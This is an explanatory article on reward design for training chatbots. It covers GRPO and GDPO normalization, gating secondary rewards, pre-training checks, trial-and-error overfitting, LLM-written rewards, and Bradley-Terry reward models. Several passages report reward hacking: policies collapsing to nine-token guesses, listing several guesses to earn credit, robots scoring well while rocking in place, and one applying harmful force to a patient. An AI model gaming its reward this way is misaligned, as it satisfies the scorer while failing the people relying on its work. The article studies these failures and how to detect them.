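Suppose the policy answers a hard question four times and is wrong every time, twice politely and twice rudely. A wrong answer scores 0 and rudeness subtracts r, so the rewards are 0, 0, −r and −r. Their mean is −r/2, and each reward lies r/2 away from it, so s is r/2. The advantages are then

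- polite and wrong: (0 + r/2) / (r/2) = +1
- rude and wrong: (−r + r/2) / (r/2) = −1

The penalty has canceled, so r = 0.01 pushes the policy as hard as r = 10. Tone is all that the policy learns from this question, and training makes the polite wrong answers more likely. (Programs usually add a small constant to s, such as 0.0001, to avoid dividing by zero. At r = 0.01 this changes the advantages only from 1 to 0.98.)

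*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the general rule that the weight on a secondary reward roughly cancels when all the answers in a group earn the same reward for correctness, and generally does not when their correctness rewards differ. The table compares the hard question with one for which the policy gives two right answers and two wrong ones, with one polite and one rude answer in each pair. It shows how much larger the advantage is for a polite answer than for an equally correct rude one.

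| Penalty r | All four answers wrong | Two right, two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.99 |

A designer who sets r = 0.01 so that politeness only breaks ties gets that result on the second question, but on the first, the push toward politeness is 100 times as strong. Groups like the first, in which the answers are all right or all wrong, are common. Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight on mathematics problems.

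The penalty also cancels when every answer is right. That can be useful, because even the weight of 0.001 considered under strict priority would then teach the policy to be polite. But if three correct answers are polite and one is rude, the rude one gets an advantage of −1.73 at any r, the same as a single wrong answer would get among three right ones. *GDEPO* (2026) shows more generally that other parts of the reward can give a correct answer a negative advantage. *EFRame* (2025) had already noted that when the answers are all right or all wrong, training may penalize right ones for being long or reward wrong ones for being short.

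Dividing by a small standard deviation of the rewards, s, also magnifies grading errors. If a grader scores four equally polite wrong answers 0.70, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.71, the advantages are again close to −1 and +1, although the differences are only noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on this noise that quadruples when s halves.

### Normalizing each criterion separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, points out another loss of information. Suppose a group has two answers, and correctness and politeness are worth 1 point each. The first answer is wrong and rude, so it scores 0. The second scores 1 if it is correct but rude, and 2 if it is correct and polite. GRPO gives the two answers advantages of −1 and +1 in either case, so a correct and polite answer gets no larger an advantage than a correct but rude one.

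Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization or GDPO, normalizes each criterion before adding them:

A_C = (C − m_C) / s_C
A_P = (P − m_P) / s_P
A = w_C × A_C + w_P × A_P

C and P are the scores for correctness and politeness, and each has its own mean and standard deviation within the group. If all the answers tie on a criterion, it contributes nothing. With equal weights, the second answer now gets +1 if it is correct but not polite and +2 if it is both. (The paper gives 0.71 and 1.41 because it uses a slightly different standard deviation.) Finally, GDPO normalizes A over the whole batch of questions by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

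The weights now enter after the division by the group's spread, so that division can't cancel them. For the four wrong answers, A_C is 0 and A_P is +1 or −1, which leaves +w_P or −w_P. Suppose the batch contains one other question, which the policy answers politely four times, getting it right twice. With w_C = 1, the final advantages are:

| Weight on politeness | Polite answers to the hard question | Right answers to the other question |
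|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.01 | +1.41 |
| 0.3 | +0.41 | +1.35 |
| 10 | +1.41 | +0.14 |

Under GRPO, all of these would be +1. The batch step would bring the cancellation back only if the answers to each question in the batch were either all correct or all incorrect.

GDPO still doesn't apply the trade-off that a designer worked out for the raw scores. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect divides each weight by the criterion's standard deviation in the group, so rare faults are penalized more. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are right and only one is rude. The standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for politeness, so with a correctness weight of 1, a politeness weight of 0.3 acts like 0.62. If the rude answer is correct, its advantage before the batch step is 1 − 1.16 = −0.16, and training makes it less likely.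 As a chatbot becomes more polite, each remaining rude answer is penalized more, which the designer may or may not want.

Liu and colleagues also overstate GDPO's ability to distinguish answers with the same total score. In their example, three answers each score 1 point, two by meeting one criterion and the third by meeting the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of 0. They claim that GDPO would not, but with equal weights it does, because the normalized scores for the two criteria are exact opposites and cancel. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Multi-Reward Hacking* for any group in which every answer meets exactly one of two criteria. So if every answer in a group is either correct and rude or wrong and polite, the policy learns nothing from that group under equal weights.

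### Removing the division

A designer could instead drop the division by s, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* recommends. The four wrong answers would then have advantages of +r/2 and −r/2, which are proportional to the penalty. The two-answer example would also give the right result.

Liu and colleagues tested this on tool calling, in which a model must write its requests to outside programs in a fixed format. The format score was 0 or 1, and the correctness score ran from −3 to 3. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each algorithm, using four answers per question.

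| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model learned to call tools about as accurately as with GRPO but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The score ranges probably contributed too, since correctness could vary by 6 points and format by only 1. Under ordinary GRPO, when a group of responses ties on correctness, the division scales any difference in format up to a full-sized update. The effect that cancels a designer's penalty may therefore also have taught the model the format. *Two is better than one* (2026) likewise finds that when raw scores are added, the criterion that varies more dominates, and that normalizing each criterion first lets the weights control the mix as intended.

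For a chatbot, the result suggests that dropping the division is risky when politeness has a very small weight. It does not show that the model would fail to learn politeness if both scores ran from 0 to 1.

### Short answers first, correct answers later

In a second set of experiments, Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned another. Length is the paper's closest thing to a style criterion, and it conflicts with correctness because hard problems require long reasoning.

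Under both algorithms, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO. After about 400 steps, it began to fall again under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO.

The policy learns the easier criterion, brevity, first because it can already produce a short response some of the time on almost every question. Most groups therefore contain both short and long responses, so training can reinforce the short ones, whereas many groups contain no correct answer to reinforce. Once every response is short, differences in reward come mostly from correctness.

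The table gives the models' accuracy on AIME, one of five mathematics tests, with the share of responses over 4,000 tokens in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, but all six trained models were less accurate than the models they started from, even though correctness was half of the reward. The paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" holds for length on all five mathematics tests, but on accuracy GRPO was ahead in 4 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs for mathematics, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

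### A smaller weight or a condition

A designer who saw accuracy fall would probably lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points under either algorithm. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. GDPO no longer cancels the weight, but the length reward is still easy to earn when it is worth only half a point.

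They then gave the length point only to correct responses, which is a gate.

| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always counts | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length always counts | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO and the gate, accuracy rose above that of the untrained model, but about one response in eight was too long, compared with one in 500 without the gate. On the other four tests, the gate changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. Changing the weights also had more predictable effects with the gate, and lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses.

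Li and colleagues found a much worse version of the same failure. They rewarded mathematics answers for being correct and for being shorter than 200 tokens, a far tighter limit. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B solved a new problem at least once in four attempts.

| Training | Solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness alone | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
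| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Equal weights, no division by s | 21.2% | 9 |
| Each criterion normalized separately | 21.7% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

At nine tokens, the model was writing only a guess. The separate normalization here comes from *MO-GRPO* (2025), an earlier method that resembles GDPO without the batch step. This normalization did no better than the others, and neither did removing the division, so the canceling penalty can't be the only cause. Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy with three options, that GRPO ends up favoring the easier of two equally rewarded criteria wherever it starts. The 200-token limit probably made recovery harder too, because a policy that writes nine tokens has no room to work out an answer, while 4,000 tokens leave plenty.

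A low weight can work for one model and fail for another. Li and colleagues replaced the reward for brevity with a point for any negative answer, a flaw that a real grader might have. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 61.6%, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell to 4.0% and almost all of its answers were negative.

### What carries over to politeness

The cancellation is arithmetic, so it applies to politeness as much as to length. A chatbot seems likely to learn politeness before correctness, since it can be courteous about a question it can't answer. But style is not always easier to learn. In the tool-calling run that *SAW* (2026) reports, correctness leveled off quickly while the format score was still changing. A designer can find out which criterion is learned first by plotting each one's score separately during the first hundred steps or so.

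Rewarding politeness may reduce accuracy less than rewarding brevity does. Shortening an answer removes reasoning that the model may need, while a courteous phrase takes up little space. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models were less accurate, which suggests that politeness also reduces accuracy somewhat, although those models learned by imitation rather than from a reward.

Politeness is also harder to grade than length. A program counts tokens without error, but a person or a model has to judge politeness, and GDPO magnifies that judge's rare mistakes. If the grader was wrong about the one rude answer out of 16 in the example, training would discourage a correct and polite answer. A gate also ignores the style of wrong answers, which matters more for rudeness than for length.

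None of these experiments trains a chatbot on correctness and politeness together. The closest is in *RVPO*, by Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) of Apple. They trained models on the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, treating each of the 5 to 17 criteria as a separate reward, and scored the answers on HealthBench. They ran each method five times at each model size. The table gives the average best score during training, then the score at the end.

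| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | RVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.179, 0.064 | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.180, 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 0.213, 0.035 | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.214, 0.152 |
| 14 billion | 0.232, 0.039 | 0.207, 0.042 | 0.254, 0.217 |

GDPO had no clear advantage over GRPO here, and both got much worse late in training. At 7 billion parameters, GDPO's best models averaged 43.1% on communication quality but only 12.3% on completeness. This pattern fits the idea that the easier criteria dominate training, though completeness may also be harder for small models.

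RVPO, Montero and colleagues' own method, replaces GDPO's average of the normalized scores with a soft minimum, which gives more weight to the criteria an answer does worst on. A correct but rude answer with scores of +1 and −1 then ranks below one that is average on both. A polite but wrong answer with the opposite scores ranks just as low, because the formula gives correctness no extra weight.

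The comparison is also unfair to GDPO because Montero and colleagues multiplied each criterion's score by its rubric weight before normalizing it, which canceled the weights. An optional criterion worth 0.3 therefore counted as much as an essential one worth 1.0. When they applied the weights after normalizing, as GDPO's formula requires, the 7-billion-parameter model finished at 0.213 instead of 0.026. That result comes from one run of each version, but the mistake is easy to make and easy to check for.

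### Attempts to improve on GDPO

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, reports that none of four GDPO variants beat a simpler method that gated the secondary rewards behind correctness. This is weak evidence against the algorithm itself, because one variant crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory. The collection recommends gating secondary rewards instead of normalizing them alongside correctness, which agrees with Li and colleagues' results. Liu and colleagues' best AIME result for the 7-billion-parameter model used both gating and normalization.

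Other researchers keep GDPO's normalization and change the weights. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shifts weight away from criteria that the policy already meets. For a chatbot, this could mean moving weight from politeness to correctness once most answers are polite. Olaleye and colleagues correct for criteria that tend to rise and fall together, since a plain sum counts their shared variation more than once. With three or four criteria, their method earned a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, but accuracy on new questions was slightly lower. The correction can also turn a weight negative, which happens for two criteria with weights of 1 and 0.3 when their correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics run where correctness and format almost always went together, the method trained the model to break the format, and the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

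## Testing and revising a reward function

A drop in a format score from 0.67 to 0.13 is easy to see on a chart, but a designer who doesn't plot the score can miss it. Simple checks like this can find many faults in a reward, and some can be done before training starts, when a correction takes minutes.

### Pairs and edits before training

The easiest check uses a list of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better. The designer scores both answers in each pair and counts how often the better one scores higher. Suppose the first draft of a reward function for the question about 91 gives 1 point for the word "no" and 0.3 for a friendly phrase.

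| Better answer | Score | Worse answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, it isn't. 91 is 7 times 13." | 1 | "Great question! Yes, it is." | 0.3 |
| "No, 7 times 13, as anyone could check." | 1 | "Yes, obviously." | 0 |
| "No, it isn't. 91 is 7 times 13." | 1 | "No, 7 times 13, as anyone could check." | 1 |
| "No, it isn't. 91 is 7 times 13." | 1 | "No, because 91 is even." | 1 |
| "It isn't, because 7 times 13 is 91." | 0 | "No doubt about it, 91 is prime." | 1 |
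| "I am not sure." | 0 | "Great question! Yes, it is." | 0.3 |

The reward gets two pairs right, ties on two and reverses two. A tie is also a failure, because training can't favor one of two answers that score the same.

Suppose the designer now gives 1 point for the words "7 times 13", subtracts 1 for calling 91 prime and subtracts 0.3 for belittling the user. This version gets all six pairs right. But the designer looked at those pairs while writing it, so this result is only weak evidence that it will score other answers correctly.

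In an edit test, the designer changes one feature of an answer and sees how the score changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used this test and found that its reward rose when an answer named extra medical items. The polite correct answer, "No, it isn't. 91 is 7 times 13", scores 1 under the revised reward.

| Edit | Change in score | Change the designer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Add "Great question!" | 0 | 0 |
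| Add "as anyone could check" | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Write "13 times 7" instead | −1 | 0 |
| Leave out the factors | −1 | a smaller loss |
| Add "It is also 9 times 11" | 0 | a loss |

The last three edits reveal faults that the pairs did not. The reward marks a correct factorization as wrong, scores a bare "No, it isn't" the same as "I am not sure", and does not penalize a false claim next to a true one.

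Neither check tests how much accuracy the reward function trades for courtesy, so the designer should also compare chatbots' average scores over many answers. Suppose every wrong answer loses 1 point. A chatbot that is always polite and right 85% of the time averages 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, while one that is always rude and right 95% of the time averages 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.60. If the designer would rather have the more accurate chatbot, the penalty for rudeness is too large, even though the function ranks all six pairs correctly.

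### Separate scores during training

The total reward can rise while the quality that matters most gets worse. Under the reward C + 0.3P, a chatbot that is correct (C) 70% of the time and polite (P) 40% of the time averages 0.82. If training makes it correct 62% of the time and polite 95% of the time, the average rises to about 0.91. A designer who plots only the total will miss the drop in correctness, which would be visible if correctness and politeness were plotted separately.

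Separate curves still depend on the criteria and the grader that the policy is learning to satisfy. The designer should therefore keep a few criteria out of the reward and periodically have a different grader apply them to a sample of answers. For the revised reward above, a good choice is "makes no false claim about 91." The policy can earn its point by listing several guesses, such as "91 is 3 times 31, 7 times 13 or 9 times 11." If it learns to do this, its reward rises while its score on the held-out criterion falls.

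The second grader matters because a grader that overlooks a fault during training will probably overlook it in the test too. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak grader's score did not reveal that the outside panel rejected some of the credits it gave. The outside grader is useful only while it has no influence on the reward. A designer who tries ten sets of weights and keeps the one with the best held-out score has started to optimize that score, and needs new held-out criteria for a fair test.

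### Reading answers after training

After training, people should read the chatbot's answers without seeing the rubric, because a reader who is checking against it might tick every item and still miss problems. For example, the chatbot may answer a question about whether 91 is prime with a definition of primes, four headings and a friendly closing line. Or it may have stopped writing "as anyone could check" but started writing "I'll explain it slowly, then," which is also condescending.

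The readers need enough information to judge each answer. Someone who doesn't know whether 91 is prime can't mark an answer to that question, and readers may need to see the whole conversation to judge its tone. It helps to include some of the highest-scoring answers along with a random sample, because a policy that has learned to exploit the reward will score well.

### Why trial and error is a risk

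When a check fails, the designer changes the reward and trains again. Most practitioners work this way, and *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studies the consequences.

They used a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to be not hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The designer chooses a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise is easy to write and matches the task exactly.

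The researchers gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. Participants earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. On average, they tried 4.1 different rewards. All the available algorithms could learn from the exact reward, yet 97% of the participants added hints.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that misstated the task. To separate faults in the reward from failures of learning, Booth and colleagues computed a nearly optimal policy for each reward and checked whether it did as well as the policy for the exact reward. Of the rewards, 83% passed when the food and water were in neighboring corners, but 47% passed when the two were as far apart as possible.

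One participant's reward gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being thirsty but not hungry, 1 for being neither, and −0.05 for being both. An agent can earn 0.5 on almost every step by standing at the water and drinking, even though the order of these values looks reasonable. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there before it becomes thirsty, so its best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and remain hungry.

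Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The bonus for each polite message reflects the same mistake, because the bonuses add up and reward a chatbot for dragging out a conversation.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm the designer used, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards with one algorithm, changing either its learning rate or its discount factor, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed free of hunger. The rankings under different settings had correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. For 107 rewards that participants had written, the correlations between four different algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.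 The exact reward performed best with two of the four algorithms.

They then retested the participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as having overfitted if at least one algorithm did clearly better with a reward the participant had tried and dropped than with the one submitted. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. In one case, the dropped reward scored 138,092 and the submitted one 1,031.

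The 68% figure is less reliable than the 53% figure. A difference of 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes counted as "clear", but that averages only 4 of the 200 steps in each episode. The retest also didn't use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so it can't show that each submitted reward was the better one under the conditions in which its author had tuned it. Some participants may simply have made a poor choice at the end of a short session. The experiments with thousands of rewards are stronger evidence that overfitting occurs, although they cover only one small world.

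A chatbot's reward can fail in the same way. If a designer tuned a rudeness penalty to 0.01 by trial and error under GRPO, then switched to an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the penalty would have almost no effect.

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward function. One states the task and stays fixed, so the designer can use it to compare results. The other is for training, and the designer may adjust it like any other setting.

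### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a way to judge a reward without training on it. A person ranks some outcomes, and the designer ranks the same outcomes by their total reward. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

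P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. For the six pairs about 91, the first reward has P = 2, Q = 2, X = 2 and Y = 0, so its coefficient is 0, while the revised reward's coefficient is 1.

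The outcomes can also be mixtures, such as a car that crashes on one trip in ten. The reward from Knox's slides ranks that car above a parked one, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs among the four outcomes (success, crash, parked and the mixture), so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that the coefficient stays the same if the designer multiplies the reward by a positive number, or adds potential-based hints and compares only outcomes with the same starting conditions. But the coefficient ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If the person ranks the five replies about 91 in the same order as the two invented sets of scores, both sets get a coefficient of 1, even though they affect training differently. Adding track records to the list would distinguish the two sets.

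To test whether the coefficient helps, the researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Everyone could see an expert's ranking of 12 recorded episodes. With only the rewards and this ranking, participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 93% of the time when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and 95% with an added chart of the two rankings. They also rated the work less demanding, at 1.96 instead of 3.19 on a scale from 1 to 7.

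The "expert" was the task's own measure, the number of steps without hunger, and the researchers used the same measure to decide which reward was better. The coefficient was therefore based on perfect information, which a real designer doesn't have. The participants also never had to write a reward. The study shows that practitioners find it hard to predict behavior by reading a reward, and that a numerical comparison helps them when the ranking behind it is right.

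### Language models that write the reward

A designer can also use a language model to automate the whole cycle of writing, training and revising. The best-known early system is Eureka (Ma et al., 2023). A language model reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes a batch of reward programs. Eureka trains a policy on each program and keeps the one whose policy does best at the task. It then gives the model a summary of how the value of each part of that reward changed during training, and the model writes a new batch.

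*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, put 14 such methods into one framework and compared six of them on simulated robots. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. In one Eureka run, on a button-pressing task for a robot arm, the best of eight reward functions in a batch produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

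The researchers also tested 30 features of these methods, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- summarizing the feedback for the language model
- choosing rewards by whether the policy completed the task
- showing the model its last four rounds of work

The four did not include feedback on each part of the reward, though that seems the obvious thing to give a designer. A person may use separate curves better than a language model does, but the study didn't test people.

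Later rounds of revision brought smaller gains, probably because the model mostly adjusted the weights in a sum. Revision also didn't bring the rewards closer to the ones that came with the simulators. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance between them shrank significantly in one and grew in ten. Closeness to the simulators' rewards didn't predict success. The process finds rewards that train well under the conditions used for training, so the warning about overfitting applies to it too.

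### High scores for the wrong behavior

Two of the study's authors watched recordings of the trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. Their completion ratings correlated well with the official scores for robot arms (0.78), but much less well for robots that care for patients (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26).

Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned more than three-quarters of the available score for walking or crawling, but raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers programmed robots to hop backward or rock in place, and these earned similar scores, confirming that the scoring was at fault. Another policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

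Two authors are a small panel, but they are enough to tell that a robot rocking in place isn't walking. They agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). Readers of a chatbot's answers would probably also agree more on whether 91 is prime than on whether a reply is courteous.

Watching the recordings also exposed mistakes in the tests. Some camera angles hid the result that a judge model was supposed to assess, and some task descriptions were inaccurate. An automatic system would have kept revising rewards to fit those descriptions.

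### Does the difficulty move to the description?

Even if a language model writes the reward, the designer still has to tell it what to reward. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested how much a good description helps. They took existing rewards for managing a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetes patient and controlling highway traffic. One language model read the code for each reward and described the reward in detail, and another tried to write a reward with the same aims from that description alone. They compared each new reward with the original using the coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues.

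When the aim was only to maximize the average speed of traffic, the new reward matched the original perfectly, with a coefficient of 1.00. When the aim was to balance speed against safe distances, the coefficient was 0.17. For an insulin reward that put the patient's health first, it was 0.21, hardly better than the 0.16 for a model given no description of the aims. These are averages of three runs, and they vary a good deal, but a detailed description doesn't guarantee a matching reward.

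The researchers propose asking for comparisons instead of a finished formula. Two language models, one playing the person with the goal and the other a facilitator, first produce a short list of measurable outcomes together. The system then generates pairs of results that differ in at most two of these outcomes, and calculates the weights from answers about which result in each pair is better. When a language model made the comparisons from the same detailed description, the coefficient for the insulin reward rose from 0.21 to 0.84. For speed and safe distances, it rose only to 0.20.

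This suggests that part of the difficulty is turning stated aims into weights, which comparisons can help with. The rest is in describing the aims, because no method can supply what the description omits. "Be correct and courteous" doesn't specify how many extra errors courtesy is worth. A language model that turns the phrase into C + 0.3P sets that tradeoff, perhaps without the designer ever noticing.

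A description may also need to cover how a system should do its task. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) have a language model write one reward for choosing the next step of a long task and another for carrying it out. They prove that this pair can express preferences, such as an order of steps, that a single reward based only on the current situation and action cannot. A tutoring chatbot could similarly have one reward for when to give a hint and another for the hint's tone. A person still has to describe the order or tone they want.

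### Which errors in a reward matter

No designer will remove every error from a reward function, but some errors do little damage. In an April 2026 paper, Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect on training, which depends on how likely the policy is to give the wrongly scored answer and whether that answer scores above the policy's average.

Suppose the designer intends to give 1 to the polite correct answer about 91, 0.9 to the rude correct one, 0.1 to the polite wrong one and 0 to the rude wrong one. A strong policy gives these answers 50%, 30%, 19% and 1% of the time. A weak policy gives the polite correct answer 5% of the time, the polite wrong one 60% and the rude wrong one 35%. The table shows what happens when the reward function mis-scores the polite wrong answer. As before, the push on an answer is its probability times its advantage.

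| Policy | Score for the polite wrong answer | Push on it | Push on the polite correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 0.1, as intended | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Able | 0.3 | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| Able | 1.2 | +0.04 | +0.001 |
| Weak | 0.1, as intended | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Weak | 0.3 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

For the able policy, giving the wrong answer a score of 0.3 is nearly harmless, because the answer still scores below average and becomes less likely. A score of 1.2 is harmful because it makes the wrong answer the highest-scoring one. For the weak policy, even 0.3 is harmful because it is above that policy's average of 0.23. Training then reinforces the wrong answer along with the correct one, which can delay learning for a long time.

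Errors in scoring very rare answers are also harmless over a training run of a given length, because those answers barely influence the policy. Some errors are helpful, such as a low score that keeps a policy from settling on "I am not sure."

A reward function that ranks obvious pairs of answers wrongly needs fixing, but it may still train a model badly even if it ranks them correctly. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models with 13 reward models and compared how much the language models improved with how often each reward model ranked answers correctly. They also tried a version of the ranking test that didn't count mistakes about answers scoring below the policy's average. This version usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

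A reward therefore has to be accurate mainly for answers that the policy gives often and that score above its average. Those answers change as the policy learns, so the designer should keep adding pairs from the policy's recent answers instead of relying on a list made before training. The theory behind this advice covers one question at a time, so it leaves out habits that spread from one question to another. A "harmless" scoring error is also harmless only to training. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose once in 100,000 answers, a wrong score for that answer will hardly affect what the policy learns, but the answer can still injure a child.

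## Learning the reward from human comparisons instead

A designer who has collected pairs of answers to test a reward can also use such pairs to build one. Many people who could not write a formula for courtesy can still say which of two replies is more courteous. The usual alternative to a hand-written reward is therefore to have people compare answers and train a reward model to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. The designer doesn't have to decide how many points to deduct for an insult, because the reward model learns the deduction from people's comparisons.

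### How votes become scores

Reward models commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so the votes determine only the gap between them. If a share p of raters prefers A, the gap that fits their votes is

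r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose a chatbot is asked whether 91 is prime, and 70% of raters prefer the rude correct answer, "No, 7 times 13, as anyone could check," to the polite wrong one, "Great question! Yes, it is." The learned reward for the correct answer is then higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

| Share of raters who prefer A | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
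| 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

The reward model is a neural network that reads an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts it to reduce the average, over all votes, of

loss = −ln P(the preferred answer over the other).

If 70 of 100 votes go to the rude correct answer, the average loss is 0.69 when the model scores both answers equally, 0.61 when it scores the rude one 0.85 higher, and 0.73 when it scores the rude one 2 higher. Training therefore moves the gap between the scores toward 0.85. Because the model takes the text as input, it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

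The gap between two replies' scores reflects how many raters agree, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. If 99% of raters slightly prefer a reply without a spelling mistake, that reply leads by 4.60 points, while a wrong dose of medicine that only a pharmacist would notice may not lower a reply's score at all. A 70% vote also produces the same gap whether every rater picks the winning reply 70% of the time, or 70% of raters always want the truth and 30% always want kindness.

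### Backflips from 900 comparisons

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues learned rewards from human comparisons for much more complex tasks than earlier researchers had. Raters watched two clips of one to two seconds each and usually picked the better one within five seconds. They judged less than 1% of the system's behavior, and a reward model trained on their choices scored the rest. A backflip is hard to describe in a formula but easy to recognize, and a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

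Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips instead of marking them on a scale because the comparisons were much more consistent. They also assumed that a rater chooses at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, if 70% of votes favor one clip, the implied gap between the two clips' scores is 0.96 instead of 0.85, and a careless vote against an obviously better clip distorts the scores less.

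The comparisons have to continue during training. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Similarly, raters who see only a chatbot's early answers can't vote against a reply that lists six guesses at the factors of 91 if the policy starts writing such replies later.

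### An exchange rate set by the raters

Suppose 70% of raters prefer the rude correct answer to the polite wrong one, which is a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose also that 80% of them prefer the polite correct answer to the rude correct one, a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The polite correct answer then scores 1.39 + 0.85, or about 2.23, above the polite wrong one, so correctness is worth 2.23 points and politeness 1.39. If we rescale the scores so that correctness is worth 1, the penalty for rudeness is 0.62, which few designers would choose by hand. With that penalty, politeness can make up for a loss of 62 percentage points in accuracy.

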